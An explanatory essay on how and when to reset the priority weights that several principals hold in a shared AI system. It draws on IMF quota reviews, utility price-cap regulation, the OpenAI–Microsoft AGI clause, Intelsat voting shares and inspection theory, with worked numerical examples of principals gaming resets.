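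The United States has roughly 16% of the votes at the IMF, as GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* reports. The other members together have about 84%, so no decision that needs 85% can pass without US votes.

In 2010 IMF members agreed on the 14th review, a reform that shifted quota shares towards large emerging economies. The Bretton Woods Committee's *BWC Backgrounder* attributes much of the delay that followed to a five-year struggle between the US government and Congress. According to the IMF, members that had consented to their larger quotas could pay for them only after a linked amendment to the Fund's rules took effect on January 26, 2016. The delay took up a full interval between reviews. As of May 2025, two members had still not consented to their increases.

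The IMF's 15th quota review ended in 2020 without a change. The 16th, agreed in 2023, raises quotas but leaves voting shares as they are. The United States would keep its veto, yet Congress has not approved the increase. The delay is more likely due to domestic politics than to a wish to protect the US voting share, which the reform doesn't change. If so, a principal with a veto can hold up a change even when it gains nothing from the delay.

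The unfinished 16th review then led to a dispute over when work on the next one could start. In October 2024, China argued that preparation for the 17th review did not have to wait for the 16th to take effect, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2024), a group that monitors the Fund. China's share of votes is far below its share of the world economy, and a member that expects to gain from new shares has good reason not to let a delay in one review hold up the next.

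A target date for the realignment of shares also slipped. According to Context.ph, the Fund's Executive Board was to develop possible approaches, including a new quota formula, by June 2025 under the 16th review. In April 2025 the Bretton Woods Project (2025) reported that ministers had moved the date to spring 2026 and now wanted only a set of principles to guide later talks.

Those principles came in April 2026. They call for shares that better reflect members' positions in the world economy, with protection for the poorest members and no "excessive change" to any member's share in a single review. They also call for all members to put agreed reforms into effect on time. They include no new formula or date. The IMF's text records that members disagree on whether the 2008 formula still meets its aims.

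In May 2026 the IMF again extended the deadline for members to consent to quota increases under the 16th review, this time to November 15 (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). In October the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still seeking approval from Congress, and said that any realignment should be based on a new formula (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*). The present shares continue until members agree on that formula.

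Most of this also applies to a shared AI if consent to new weights is counted using the old ones. Such a system has no exact counterpart to national legislatures, but a company's board or a ministry could cause a similar delay. The harm from delay could grow much faster, because the system can make thousands of decisions while its principals wait for one signature.

The principals could instead let new weights take effect on the scheduled date unless a large majority votes to stop them. A principal with 16% of the votes could no longer hold up the change alone. This works only if a formula produces the new weights. If the principals still have to bargain over them, there are no new weights to put into effect on the date, and the default for failed talks applies.

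### British price cuts before the scheduled review

A reset can also come too early. British regulators capped the prices of privatized electricity companies for several years at a time. A company that cut its costs below the level the regulator expected could keep the difference until the next review. This gave it a reason to become more efficient, as long as it trusted that the review would not be brought forward.

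The first price caps turned out to be too generous, and profits were high. Moretto and Valbonesi's *Firm Regulation and Profit Sharing* (2007) describes how the regulator then cut prices between 1994 and 1995, well before the official review due in 1999. Customers got some of the money back sooner, but a company that has seen one early cut may expect another whenever it does well.

The same fear could discourage a principal from improving its forecasts. Suppose B can spend 100 on better data that would raise its weight by 0.2, and benefits are again worth 100 per step. If the weights stay in place for ten steps, B gains 200 from the data. If A can call a reset after three steps, B gains only 60, so it won't buy the data and the system goes without better forecasts.

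Moretto and Valbonesi don't measure that loss, since their model assumes the company makes no new investments. They ask when a regulator can make a company give up high profits that no court could verify. The regulator can only threaten to revoke the company's contract. Revoking it is costly for the regulator too, so the threat is credible only when profits are above a certain level. Above that level, the company accepts lower profits because losing the contract would cost it more.

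Even then, the two sides can argue about which level of profit should lead to a cut and how prices should move afterwards. The regulator needs audited cost figures, which are often hard to get. In a shared system the weights are on record, so a principal can easily prove that a rival's weight has passed 0.8, but it is harder to prove that the rival got there through luck or a badly designed rule rather than skill.

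The chance of an unscheduled review can do some good. In an earlier model by Bawa and Sibley, it tempers a regulated firm's incentive to build more plant than it needs, because overbuilding raises profits and makes a price cut more likely. A principal that gained weight by exploiting a fault in the scoring would likewise have more to fear from an early reset. The principals could therefore allow an early reset for proven errors in the rule, but not for a high weight alone.

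### Triggers that principals can pull

The principals might agree on a trigger instead of a fixed date, such as a full reset whenever a weight drops below 0.1. This would help a principal before its influence disappears. But principals influence their own weights, so they could still affect when the reset happens.

Suppose A has a weight of 0.12, and the system is about to observe an event that both principals consider 99% likely. B reports 99%, but A deliberately reports 50%. When the event happens, A's bad forecast lowers its weight to 0.064, which triggers the reset and raises its weight to 0.5.

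A principal that isn't weak can do this too. With a weight of 0.4, A could report 10% for the same event. If the event happens, A's weight falls to 0.063 and the reset then returns it to 0.5. If, as is unlikely, the event doesn't happen, A's weight jumps to 0.98. The trigger therefore lets any trailing principal call a reset by putting a false entry in the log.

B has the opposite aim. When A's weight approaches 0.1, B can freeze it by copying A's forecasts. A could then stay at 0.11 for a long time, just above the level at which it would get help. But if A's forecasts are bad, copying them will make the system plan badly for B too.

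The principals could require the weight to stay below 0.1 for five steps before the reset. This waiting period would deter principals that don't need the help, but not those near the threshold. If A lowers its weight from 0.4 to just under 0.1, it gives up about 30 per step, or 150 in total. After the reset it gets only 10 more per step than it did at 0.4, so it would need 15 steps to recover the loss. If A starts at 0.12, it gives up only about 10 in total and gains 38 per step after the reset.

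A smaller correction leaves less temptation to fake. If a weight below 0.1 rises only to 0.1, A gains nothing by dropping below that level. The trigger then works as a floor and can cause the same gambling problem as other floors that replace the underlying weight. A correction between a floor and a full reset still rewards faking, in proportion to the size of the jump.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

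Principals could instead tie a reset to an outside event. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft worked this way, although it governed commercial rights, not priority weights. It gave Microsoft exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and some of those rights were to end once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most work. Declaring AGI would give OpenAI more freedom, while Microsoft would benefit from delay.

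In October 2025 the companies changed the clause. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

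With the panel in place, a declaration by the interested party was no longer enough. The fixed dates limited how much depended on the panel's decision. The research rights were due to end by 2030 anyway, so a dispute in 2029 would have concerned one year of access, whereas without an end date it could have concerned permanent access. A trigger for a reset could have a similar final date.

The clause lasted only until April 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who traced its history. He quotes a joint statement of February 27 in which the companies said that the definition and process were unchanged. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) describes another amended agreement, announced on April 27, which let OpenAI offer all its services through any cloud provider, though Microsoft remained its primary cloud partner.

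In these announcements, two well-advised companies first added an outside judge and fixed dates to a vague trigger, and later dropped the clause. The announcements don't explain why they dropped it or show that either company tried to manipulate it. Principals would find it easier to use an event that anyone can check, such as the opening of a new site or the admission of a new principal, but they should still ask who could hasten or delay it.

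### Moving weights only when someone would leave

Limited-commitment models in economics have no scheduled reset date. The parties in these models benefit from staying together, but nobody can force them to stay. The weights remain constant until one party would do better by leaving, then change just enough to keep that party in.

Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall developed the idea in 1988 for wage contracts. A firm protects a worker from swings in the market wage, but the worker can leave when the market wage is above the contract wage, and the firm can hire someone else when it is below. For each state of the market, there is a range of wages that both would accept. The best contract keeps last period's wage if it is still in that range and otherwise moves it to the nearest end.

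Narayana Kocherlakota (1996) studied people who share the risk of uncertain incomes without being able to commit to future payments. Ethan Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) extended the approach to households in a village. In their version, the thing that stays constant or moves is the relative weight of each household's well-being in the joint plan, which is close to a priority weight. With two principals, the rule is

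$$w_t=\min\{b_t,\ \max\{a_t,\ w_{t-1}\}\}$$

where $w_t$ is A's weight at step *t*, $a_t$ is the lowest weight at which A would stay, and $b_t$ is the highest weight for A at which B would stay.

The following invented example simplifies the models by having each principal compare only its current benefits inside and outside the system. Total benefits are 100 per step.

| Step | A could get alone | B could get alone | Range for A's weight | A's weight |
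|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 36 | 40 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 20 | 70 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.30 |

At step 2, A has an outside offer worth 36, and its weight rises by 0.06, compared with 0.20 under a full reset. At step 3 the offer is gone, but A keeps the higher weight. In the full models, this persistence is useful because a party that cares about the future will stay for a small lasting increase, whereas a one-time benefit would have to be much larger. If both parties care enough about the future, a single weight can be acceptable to both in every situation, and the weights stop changing.

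Ligon, Thomas and Worrall tested their model on data from three Indian villages. It could explain how households' consumption responded over time to changes in their income, which a model of full risk sharing could not, but it failed to explain how consumption was distributed across households. The villagers had no written rule of this kind, so the result shows only that people with informal arrangements can behave as if they followed one.

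The models suit a shared system whose main danger is that a principal will leave. They offer little to a principal who has almost no weight and no good alternative outside the system. If Firm B has a weight of 0.0003 and would get nothing on its own, its weight stays at 0.0003. The models also assume that the parties agree on the odds of future events. A system could first update the weights according to how accurate each party's predictions were and then apply the correction above, but the original proofs don't cover that combination.

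In the standard versions, a party that leaves can't come back. If A could leave for a good offer and return afterwards, it would need a higher weight to stay. B might then gain nothing from keeping A, and the range would be empty.

### Feigned readiness to leave

All these models assume that everyone can see what a party could get outside the system, but a shared system would often have to rely on what the parties claim. Suppose A could get 20 alone but says it has an offer worth 45. If the system accepts this claim, A's weight rises from 0.30 to 0.45. Because the rise persists, A gains an extra 15 per step from one bluff until B has an attractive offer of its own.

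B could call A's bluff and let it leave. But B gets 55 by conceding and only 40 alone, so it would rather concede even if it doubts A's claim, and A knows this. Like Moretto and Valbonesi's regulator when profits are only moderately high, B would lose more by carrying out its threat than by giving way. If A can also withdraw its claim once B challenges it, A loses nothing by bluffing.

The challenge could be made credible by a rule, agreed in advance, that the system draws a lot for each claim, with some chance that the claimant must leave and take its outside offer. A principal that really has an offer of 45 loses nothing, since it gets 45 either way. A bluffer gains 15 per step if it stays and loses 10 per step if it has to leave, so the chance of a forced exit must be above 60% to deter it. For a smaller bluff of 35, a chance above one third is enough.

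These odds are high, given that each forced exit also ends a partnership worth keeping. A trial separation would do less damage but also deter less. If A must spend five steps outside before returning to its old weight, and a successful bluff would last 20 steps, the chance of a trial must be above 86% to deter bluffing.

Asking a principal for evidence of its outside options is probably easier. A signed offer from another supplier, or a working system that an auditor has tested, is harder to fake than a statement. The principals could also let a rise in weight lapse unless the claimant renews its evidence, which limits the gain from a single bluff. But a principal with a genuine offer would need a larger rise to stay if it expected the rise to end, so the principals would lose part of the benefit of lasting increases. Demanding evidence also gives principals a reason to obtain outside offers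 they don't intend to use, much as they might build up their fallbacks before a renegotiation round.

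## Choosing the record on which new weights are based

A reset can return the weights to fixed shares, such as 0.5 each, regardless of what the principals have done since the last reset. It can also calculate new weights from a record of how accurate each principal's forecasts were, how much data or money it contributed, or how much it used the system. Principals may prefer weights based on a record because circumstances change. For example, a firm that now supplies most of the data is unlikely to accept the share it agreed to when it supplied none.

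When new weights depend on a record instead of being fixed shares, what a principal does beforehand affects its next weight, so each principal has a reason to make its record look better. It can exaggerate its forecasts, but there are safer ways. If the record covers accuracy, a principal can forecast only easy events, or wait to report until the outcome is nearly certain. If it covers contributions, a principal can supply duplicate data, and if it covers use, it can send requests it doesn't need. Scoring everyone on the same events, with the same reporting deadline, would deal with both ways of inflating accuracy. Padded use is harder to catch because often only the principal knows what it needed.

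The record window is the period of past behavior or results that the calculation counts. A short window just before the reset is the easiest to manipulate, because the principal knows when to start, has to keep up the pretense only briefly, and can change a large part of the total with a few entries.

### A worked example

In this invented example, two principals, A and B, share system benefits worth 100 per step in proportion to their weights. Every ten steps, a reset gives each principal a weight equal to its share of the requests in the record window. A normally sends 40 requests per step and B sends 60. In the last step before the reset, A sends 30 extra requests that it doesn't need, each of which reduces its net benefit by 1.

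| Record window | A's requests per step | B's requests per step | A's new weight | A's gain over the next ten steps | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step only | 70 | 60 | 0.538 | 138.5 | +108.5 |
| Average of ten steps | 43 | 60 | 0.417 | 17.5 | −12.5 |

The same 30 requests earn A a good profit with the short window but lose money with the long one. If the new weights are based on the average, A could reach 0.538 by padding all ten steps, but that would cost 300 for the same gain of 138.5.

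B can pad its record too. With the one-step window, both would keep adding requests until each sent 250 in the last step, because beyond that point another request costs more than it brings in. Their new weights would be 0.5 each. After paying for its pointless requests, A would have 290 from the next ten steps instead of the 400 it gets when neither pads, and B would have 310 instead of 600. With the ten-step average, even one pointless request would cost either of them more than it brings in.

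In this example, making the window ten times as long has the same effect as making each false entry ten times as expensive. If a pointless request cost only 0.1, the ten-step average would be as easy to exploit as the one-step window was at a cost of 1. Software can generate requests with very little effort, so use is a poor record unless principals pay for each request. Even then, if the system returns its fees to the principals in proportion to their weights, a principal with a weight of 0.4 recovers 40% of what it spends on pointless requests.

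### Luck and delay

A longer window also reduces the effect of luck. In the security example, Firm A correctly expected 60% of alerts to be genuine and Firm B expected 40%. If a reset compared them on a single alert, B would look more accurate 40% of the time. With ten alerts this chance falls to 17%, and with fifty to about 6%.

A long window, however, responds slowly to real changes. Suppose A's genuine use rises from 40 to 90 requests per step halfway through the ten steps, while B's stays at 60. The last step alone would give A a weight of 0.60, but the ten-step average gives it 0.52. The principals could count recent steps more heavily, but that would restore part of the reward for distorting use in the last steps.

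A record of use also tends to keep a principal's weight low once it has collapsed. A principal with almost no weight gets little from the system and so has little reason to use it. Its low use then leads to another low weight, however long the window is. A record of contributions could have the same effect.

### Test years in utility regulation

Regulators who set prices for monopolies have long had to choose such a record. In *Incentive Regulation and Benchmarking*, a report for Australia's competition regulator, Darryl Biggar describes what happens when they rely on a "test year", usually the latest year before a review for which data are available. If the next prices depend only on costs in that year, a firm has strong reasons to save money in all the other years, but much less reason to save in the test year, when it may even gain from higher costs. If reviews are five years apart and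 prices fully follow test-year costs, each extra dollar of cost in the test year brings the firm five dollars of later revenue.

Biggar cites a report by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the British energy regulator. The report found some evidence that regulated companies in several sectors had put off savings available in the last years of a period, then cut costs rapidly just after the review. In Australia, only the gas company GasNet had completed a five-year period when Biggar wrote. Its operating and maintenance costs from 1998 to 2002 fell and then rose again before the review. Biggar considers this consistent with weaker incentives at the end of the period, but not proof. Five yearly figures from one company can't rule out other causes, such as repairs that happened to fall due.

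How firms classify costs can also distort the record. A regulator may treat running costs and investment differently, and a firm may be able to replace one with the other or record the same expense under either heading. It will prefer whichever heading leads to better prices. A shared system would have the same problem if it rewarded accurate forecasts but not useful data, or counted some types of request but not others. Averaging over time doesn't help, because a principal can misclassify its entries at every step.

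Biggar also criticized how Australian regulators used past costs. Firms submitted estimates for the next period and outside experts judged them, but nobody had specified which past years the experts should consider. If a firm's costs formed a U-shaped record, the experts might have used the highest cost, the lowest or the average. Without knowing which, Biggar couldn't work out how strongly the system encouraged savings. If a panel sets priority weights "in view of past conduct", principals will likewise have to guess what counts. If the panel publishes its formula, a principal can see how to game it, but the other principals can also calculate in advance whether that principal would gain by doing so.

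Rather than use a simple average, he would keep incentives constant over time by tying the present value of future prices to the present value of past costs. Applied to priority weights, this means counting early steps more heavily than late ones. A principal that pads its record early makes the sacrifice sooner but gets the reward on the same date, so early padding is already less attractive. If each step of delay reduces value by 5%, the first of ten steps would have to count about 59% more than the last to make padding equally unattractive at every step. Principals who wanted an up-to-date record would instead count late steps more heavily.

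### Pint's comparison of hearings and records

Pint (1992), in *Price-Cap versus Rate-of-Return Regulation in a Stochastic-Cost Model*, separated the effect of the record from the effect of the date. In her mathematical model, a firm's costs vary partly by chance, but the firm can also raise them by buying too much capital or letting its managers slack off. She compared a price cap with rate-of-return regulation, under which prices let the firm cover its costs and earn a permitted return on its capital. Under rate-of-return regulation, hearings come at partly random intervals and the regulator uses test-year costs. Under a price cap, hearings come at fixed intervals and the regulator uses average costs since the previous hearing.

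Both systems led to overinvestment and slack. Pint then varied the timing and the record one at a time in a numerical example. In the table, welfare means the combined benefit to consumers and the firm.

| Hearings | Costs that set the price | Welfare | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic intervals | Test year | Starting point | – |
| Fixed intervals | Test year | Higher, if hearings are not too frequent | Mostly the firm |
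| Fixed intervals | Average since the last hearing | Much higher, close to the best possible | Mostly consumers, while profits fell |

Fixed dates helped because the firm wasted money mainly when it knew a hearing was coming, and ran more efficiently in between. But it could still inflate the costs that set its next price, so it kept most of the benefit. If the price had been based on average costs over the interval, the firm would have had to waste money throughout to keep prices high, which was unprofitable.

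The stochastic hearings in Pint's comparison are those of rate-of-return regulation, where somebody usually has a reason to ask for a hearing and the date isn't drawn by lot. In a model by the economists Braeutigam and Quirk, a firm's losses or consumers' complaints about high profits trigger the review, so the firm can affect the date through its own costs and may see the hearing coming. Under a price cap, the firm knows the date of the next review in advance, as Cowan explains in *Price-Cap Regulation*. Pint's results therefore favor fixed dates over rate-of-return hearings, but they don't show whether a fixed date is better than an independent random draw that no principal can influence.

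Her result on averages is more useful for a shared system, because the same reasoning applies in the request example. But it comes from a model, so the improvement may not be the same size in a shared system. It also depends on waste being expensive for the firm. A principal who loses almost nothing by making false entries could keep making them for a whole interval.

### The ratchet effect

The principals discussed so far wanted their records to show more accuracy or need than they had, but under some rules principals want to show less. Economists call the tendency of targets to rise after good results the "ratchet effect". The term originally described Soviet factories, whose managers often received a harder plan after a successful year. Biggar quotes an account by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which some managers responded to new incentives with huge gains in output and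 were then accused of having been lazy or corrupt before.

Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole published a standard mathematical model of the problem in 1985. In it, a planner doesn't know how productive a firm is and can't commit to future terms. If the firm produces a lot, the planner learns that it is productive and demands more next time. A productive firm may therefore hold back to look less capable.

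The problem persists in modern regulation. According to the economist Joskow, regulators typically conduct reviews under American electricity distributors' incentive plans every three to five years, and still rely on the firms' costs to set new starting prices. Longer intervals let a firm keep its savings for longer but make customers wait longer for lower prices.

A principal in a shared system would hide its accuracy if high accuracy led to worse terms. Suppose that, to encourage improvement, principal A receives 10 in each period for every point by which its accuracy score exceeds its score in the previous period. If A raises its score by 5 points for one period, it receives an extra 50 in that period but 50 less in the next, because its target is higher. If a delay of one period reduces value by 5%, the later loss is worth 47.5, and A gains only 2.5. If the improvement is permanent, A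 receives the extra 50 once but may have to pay for better data in every period.

A longer record helps here too, because it makes A more likely to find the better data worth buying. If A's target is its average over the previous ten periods, a permanent improvement of 5 points brings A 50 in the first period, 45 in the next and so on, for a total of 275.

Choosing which entries count can also discourage principals from hiding their ability. Biggar mentions the golf handicap, an allowance for weaker players that is calculated from the ten best of a player's last 20 rounds. A few deliberately bad rounds barely change it. Principals could likewise base each other's targets on their best results, but they should avoid doing so where high scores increase a principal's weight, because a few lucky or exaggerated forecasts would count and the failures would be left out.

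The direction in which a principal wants to distort its record therefore depends on what follows from it.

| What the record determines | What a principal gains from |
|---|---|
| Weight by accuracy relative to the other principals | Looking more accurate |
| A target based on its own past accuracy | Hiding accuracy before the target is set |
| Extra weight for principals with poor forecasts | Hiding accuracy |
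| Weight by use, with cheap requests | Exaggerating need |
| Weight by use, with a bill that rises with weight | Hiding need, if the bill exceeds the value of the extra weight |
| Bargaining positions in a renegotiation round | Hiding need, because heavy use suggests a poor fallback |

A principal may face two of these rules at once. If heavy use raises a principal's weight at resets but also reveals its dependence on the system before a renegotiation, the principal might use the system heavily inside the record window and lightly just before the talks. Operators can look for such shifts by comparing each principal's entries inside the window with those just outside it. A repeated jump at the edge of the window is suspicious, particularly if it moves when the window does.

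### Satellite shares at Intelsat

Intelsat, which ran the first global communications satellite system, recalculated its members' shares from a record of use. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), set each signatory's investment share equal to its percentage of all use. A signatory was a member government or a telecommunications company it had chosen. Votes on the board also followed use. Governments signed the treaty in 1971 and it took effect in 1973.

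Under a companion agreement, Intelsat recalculated shares on March 1 each year, based on satellite use in the previous six months. It added up the charges that each signatory owed for that use and divided the total by the number of days on which charges were due. If there were fewer than 90 such days, the use didn't count. The new shares did not affect voting until the signatories' next annual meeting.

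These rules left some room for gaming. Use between March and August had no effect on the next year's shares, so a signatory could gain by moving flexible traffic into the other half of the year. The daily average also ignored days without charges. A signatory that paid 100 a day for 90 days and nothing for the rest of the window had the same recorded use as one that paid 100 a day throughout, but spent about half as much. The 90-day minimum did rule out a last-minute burst by a new user.

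There seems to be no documented case of a signatory buying needless satellite time to gain votes. This may be because most of the traffic was real telephone calls, which a signatory couldn't easily move or multiply, and because a larger share was expensive. Signatories had to provide capital in proportion to their shares, and at each recalculation those whose shares had risen paid those whose shares had fallen.

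Some members might have wanted a smaller share than their use implied. A member whose share was about to rise could ask to keep a smaller one if others agreed to take up the difference. This let it avoid a larger bill without hiding its use. The rules also set a minimum share of 0.05%, even for a member that didn't use the satellites. A Colombian decree that reproduces the agreements, *decreto 1472 de 2002* (2002), notes that members amended the provisions on smaller shares and the minimum in 1996.

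The question of which use should count is better documented. When a smaller group of countries set up Intelsat under interim agreements in 1964, there was no satellite traffic to measure, so they based the first voting shares on estimates of international telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by a research organization that works on the transition to advanced AI, reports that domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometers also counted. This raised the American share without anyone having to make false calls, because it included calls to places such as Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes.

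The 1971 treaty continued to count domestic calls across the high seas. Calls between areas separated by severe natural barriers could count only if the signatories had approved them in advance. Specialized services, such as space research or satellite broadcasting to the public, added to a member's investment share but not to its votes. The treaty also capped each board member at 40% of the votes and divided any excess equally among the others. A member at the cap gained no votes from additional use, however it classified that use.

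### Proposals to copy Intelsat for AI

Forethought presents Intelsat as a possible model for an international project to build AGI. It argues that weighted votes, with large majorities for important decisions, gave the United States primary control while leaving its allies real influence. The study doesn't claim that Intelsat is clearly better than other models, and it leaves the details of voting shares to future work. Forethought's related proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, also draws heavily on Intelsat but would base votes on each country's ownership stake and give a board seat to every country with more than 1% of the investment.

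Equity is harder to fake than usage because a country has to pay for it. Basing weights on equity also removes the reason to send pointless requests. But it lets the richest members buy influence openly, and a country that depends heavily on the system may have little say if it couldn't afford a large stake at the start.

If an AI project instead copied Intelsat's rule on use, it would lose much of the protection that telephone traffic provided. A government could have its own AI agents generate work for the shared system in any month it chose, and reviewers would struggle to tell this work from genuine demand. The project would need to charge enough for use to make such padding unprofitable, and to measure use over the whole period between resets. Members would also have to agree on which uses earn votes before they knew whose use would grow fastest.

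## Setting the interval and randomizing the date

Principals gain most from gambles, last-minute rushes and padded records when they know a reset is close. Longer intervals make these opportunities rarer, but they also leave more time for weight collapse. The principals can avoid part of this trade-off by choosing reset dates at random, so that nobody knows when a reset is close.

### How long the interval should be

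In the base example, A has a weight of 0.4 and can misreport the odds of a fair coin to win an irreversible decision. Falsely claiming certainty leaves A better off only if at most one ordinary decision remains before the reset. A more cautious false report of 76% leaves A better off with up to 15 remaining. The table compares the share of cases in which each false report benefits A with the final weight of the less accurate firm in the security example. It assumes that the irreversible decision is equally likely to come at any step of the interval and that there is one alert per step.

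| Steps between resets | Claiming certainty pays | Reporting 76% pays | Weaker firm's weight at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 100% | 0.308 |
| 20 | 10% | 80% | 0.165 |
| 50 | 4% | 32% | 0.017 |
| 100 | 2% | 16% | 0.0003 |

A 100-step interval exposes few decisions to gambling, but it leaves the weaker firm with no influence for most of that time. Shortening the interval to 10 steps lets the weaker firm keep meaningful influence, but it also makes the careful gamble always worthwhile.

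The principals could start from the lowest weight they are willing to tolerate, $w$, and work out how soon a weaker forecaster would reach it. From equal weights, this takes about

$$n=\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{1-w}{w}$$

observations, where $D$ is the average growth per observation in the logarithm of the stronger principal's weight divided by the weaker one's. For the two firms, $D$ is 0.2 × ln 1.5, or 0.081, so the weaker firm drops below 0.1 after about 27 alerts. If the firms had expected 55% and 45% of alerts to be genuine, and 55% were, it would take about 110.

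It therefore makes more sense to set the interval by the number of observations than by the calendar. One system may take a month to receive 27 alerts and another half an hour. But a principal that can create observations, for example by sending test alerts, can bring the reset forward, so the count should include only events that no principal can produce.

### A reset that can come at any step

Suppose the system draws a lot before each ordinary decision to determine whether the reset happens now. The hazard rate, $h$, is the chance that the reset comes at the next step, given that it has not come yet. If $h$ is constant, the first ordinary decision happens before the reset with probability $1-h$, the second with probability $(1-h)^2$, and so on. The expected number of ordinary decisions before the reset is the sum of these probabilities:

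$$(1-h)+(1-h)^2+(1-h)^3+\dots=\frac{1-h}{h}$$

By claiming certainty, A still gains 50 on average on the irreversible decision and loses 25.45 on each ordinary one. A has a net gain only if it expects fewer than 1.96 ordinary decisions, which requires a hazard rate above about 0.34. At a hazard rate of 0.1, A expects nine ordinary decisions, so it would lose 229 to gain 50.

But a hazard rate of 0.1 doesn't stop the careful gamble. By reporting 76%, A loses only 3.16 per ordinary decision, or 28 over nine decisions. The hazard rate has to be below about 0.059 to make that report unprofitable. At 0.05, A expects 19 ordinary decisions, and no report that could win the irreversible decision is worth making.

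Some of A's gambles would still succeed by luck, because the reset might come right after the irreversible decision. But A has to choose its report before it knows when the reset will come, so it must compare the gain with the average loss.

Random dates don't help against gambles that are worthwhile however far away the reset is, such as those made when ordinary decisions use a majority threshold, or those made by a principal already at a floor that replaces its underlying weight. If A's weight is 0.4 and such a floor is set at 0.1, A loses only 9.64 per ordinary decision by claiming certainty, and the hazard rate must be below 0.16 instead of 0.34.

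### Drawing the date evenly from a window

Principals may prefer to agree on a window, such as a particular month, and choose the date uniformly at random within it. This guarantees a reset by the end of the window, but the hazard rate rises as the window runs out. With $m$ possible slots left, the hazard rate is $1/m$, and A expects $(m-1)/2$ more ordinary decisions before the reset.

With a window of 19 slots, A initially faces an average of nine ordinary decisions, the same as with a constant hazard rate of 0.1. The following table shows what happens as the window passes without a reset.

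| Slots left | Hazard rate | Ordinary decisions A expects | Cost of claiming certainty | Net result for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 9 | 229.0 | −179.0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 114.5 | −64.5 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2 | 50.9 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 38.2 | +11.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 12.7 | +37.3 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | +50.0 |

The gamble is worthwhile in the last four slots, which the system reaches in 4 of 19 intervals, or 21%. Lengthening the window helps less against the careful gamble. With 60 slots, reporting 76% is worthwhile in the last 32, which the system reaches more than half the time. A constant hazard rate with the same average wait would mean that report wasn't worthwhile in any slot.

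To keep the temptation equal at every step, the principals need a constant hazard rate. If $E_t$ is the number of ordinary decisions that A expects at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the hazard rate there, then

$$E_t=(1-h_t)(1+E_{t+1})$$

If $E_t$ equals $E$ at every step, $h_t$ must always be $1/(1+E)$. A can then learn nothing about the reset from the time that has passed. Under any rule with a latest possible date, the hazard rate eventually reaches 1, and A again faces a known last period. A hazard rate that falls over time avoids this, but for the same average interval it produces more very short and very long intervals.

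### Delays, padded records and investment

Random dates also reduce the reward for stalling. In the earlier example of a delayed decision, A had a weight of 0.3 and B had 0.7, and each step of delay destroyed 5% of the value. If A knew the reset date, it would stall for up to nine steps to reach it. With a constant hazard rate, each step of waiting gives A the same chance of having its weight reset to 0.5. Waiting is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 8%, so at a hazard rate of 5% A would decide immediately.

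B still has some reason to rush. If the decision needs one more step of work and the hazard rate is 0.05, B would accept a loss of about 6% to avoid waiting, compared with 32% one step before a known reset. Nearly all of the 6% is the ordinary 5% loss from delay.

A random date also makes padding a record less profitable. When the new weights depended only on requests in the last step, A could lose 30 by making pointless requests and gain 138.5 over the next ten steps. If each step has a 10% chance of being the last, the same requests gain A about 14 on average. Even a single pointless request then loses A more than it gains, as with a ten-step record window. But one step's requests would still determine the weights, so a random date doesn't replace a longer window where use varies by chance.

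Randomizing the date also changes when a firm has a reason to invest. In the earlier example, B could spend 100 on data that raised its weight by 0.2, worth 20 per step until the next reset. With a fixed ten-step interval, B would buy the data only if more than five steps remained. With a constant hazard rate of 0.1, B can expect nine more steps of benefit whenever it buys, so it always has a reason to invest. However, a cautious firm may dislike the 10% chance of losing the whole benefit at the next step.

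Klevorick (1973), in *The Behavior of a Firm Subject to Stochastic Regulatory Review*, studied a similar question for regulated utilities. In his model, price reviews arrive at random times and the firm plans with them in mind, whereas the usual models assumed constant regulation. He used the model to examine whether the firm combines its inputs efficiently and how the lag between reviews affects its research and development. The comparison with priority-weight resets is closest when the firm cannot influence the review date.

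### What inspection theory adds

Economists have studied the choice between fixed and random dates most closely for inspections. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low. Effort makes high quality more likely, but nobody outside the firm can see the effort or the current quality. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. A regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals the firm's current quality, and commits in advance to a rule for when to inspect.

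The firm makes a full effort only if, at every moment $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-(r+\lambda)(T-t)}\right]\ge\frac{k(r+\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

where $T$ is the date of the next inspection, $r$ measures the firm's impatience, $\lambda$ is the rate at which quality can change and $k$ is the cost of effort. A distant inspection motivates the firm less, because the reward comes later and today's effort may no longer affect quality by then.

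Suppose $r+\lambda$ is 0.2 per year and the right side of the condition is 0.5. A regulator using fixed dates must then inspect about every three and a half years, while one using a constant hazard rate needs to inspect only once every five years on average. A fixed schedule must give the firm enough reason to work just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away, so it gives the firm more reason than it needs as the next inspection approaches. A constant hazard rate gives the firm just enough reason to work at every moment, so the regulator pays for fewer inspections.

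Fixed dates are better when the regulator mainly wants information. Right after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality and would learn nothing from another. Its uncertainty grows with time, so it does best to wait until another inspection is worth the cost. Varas and colleagues cite aircraft safety checks as a case where information matters most, and restaurant hygiene inspections as a case where incentives matter most.

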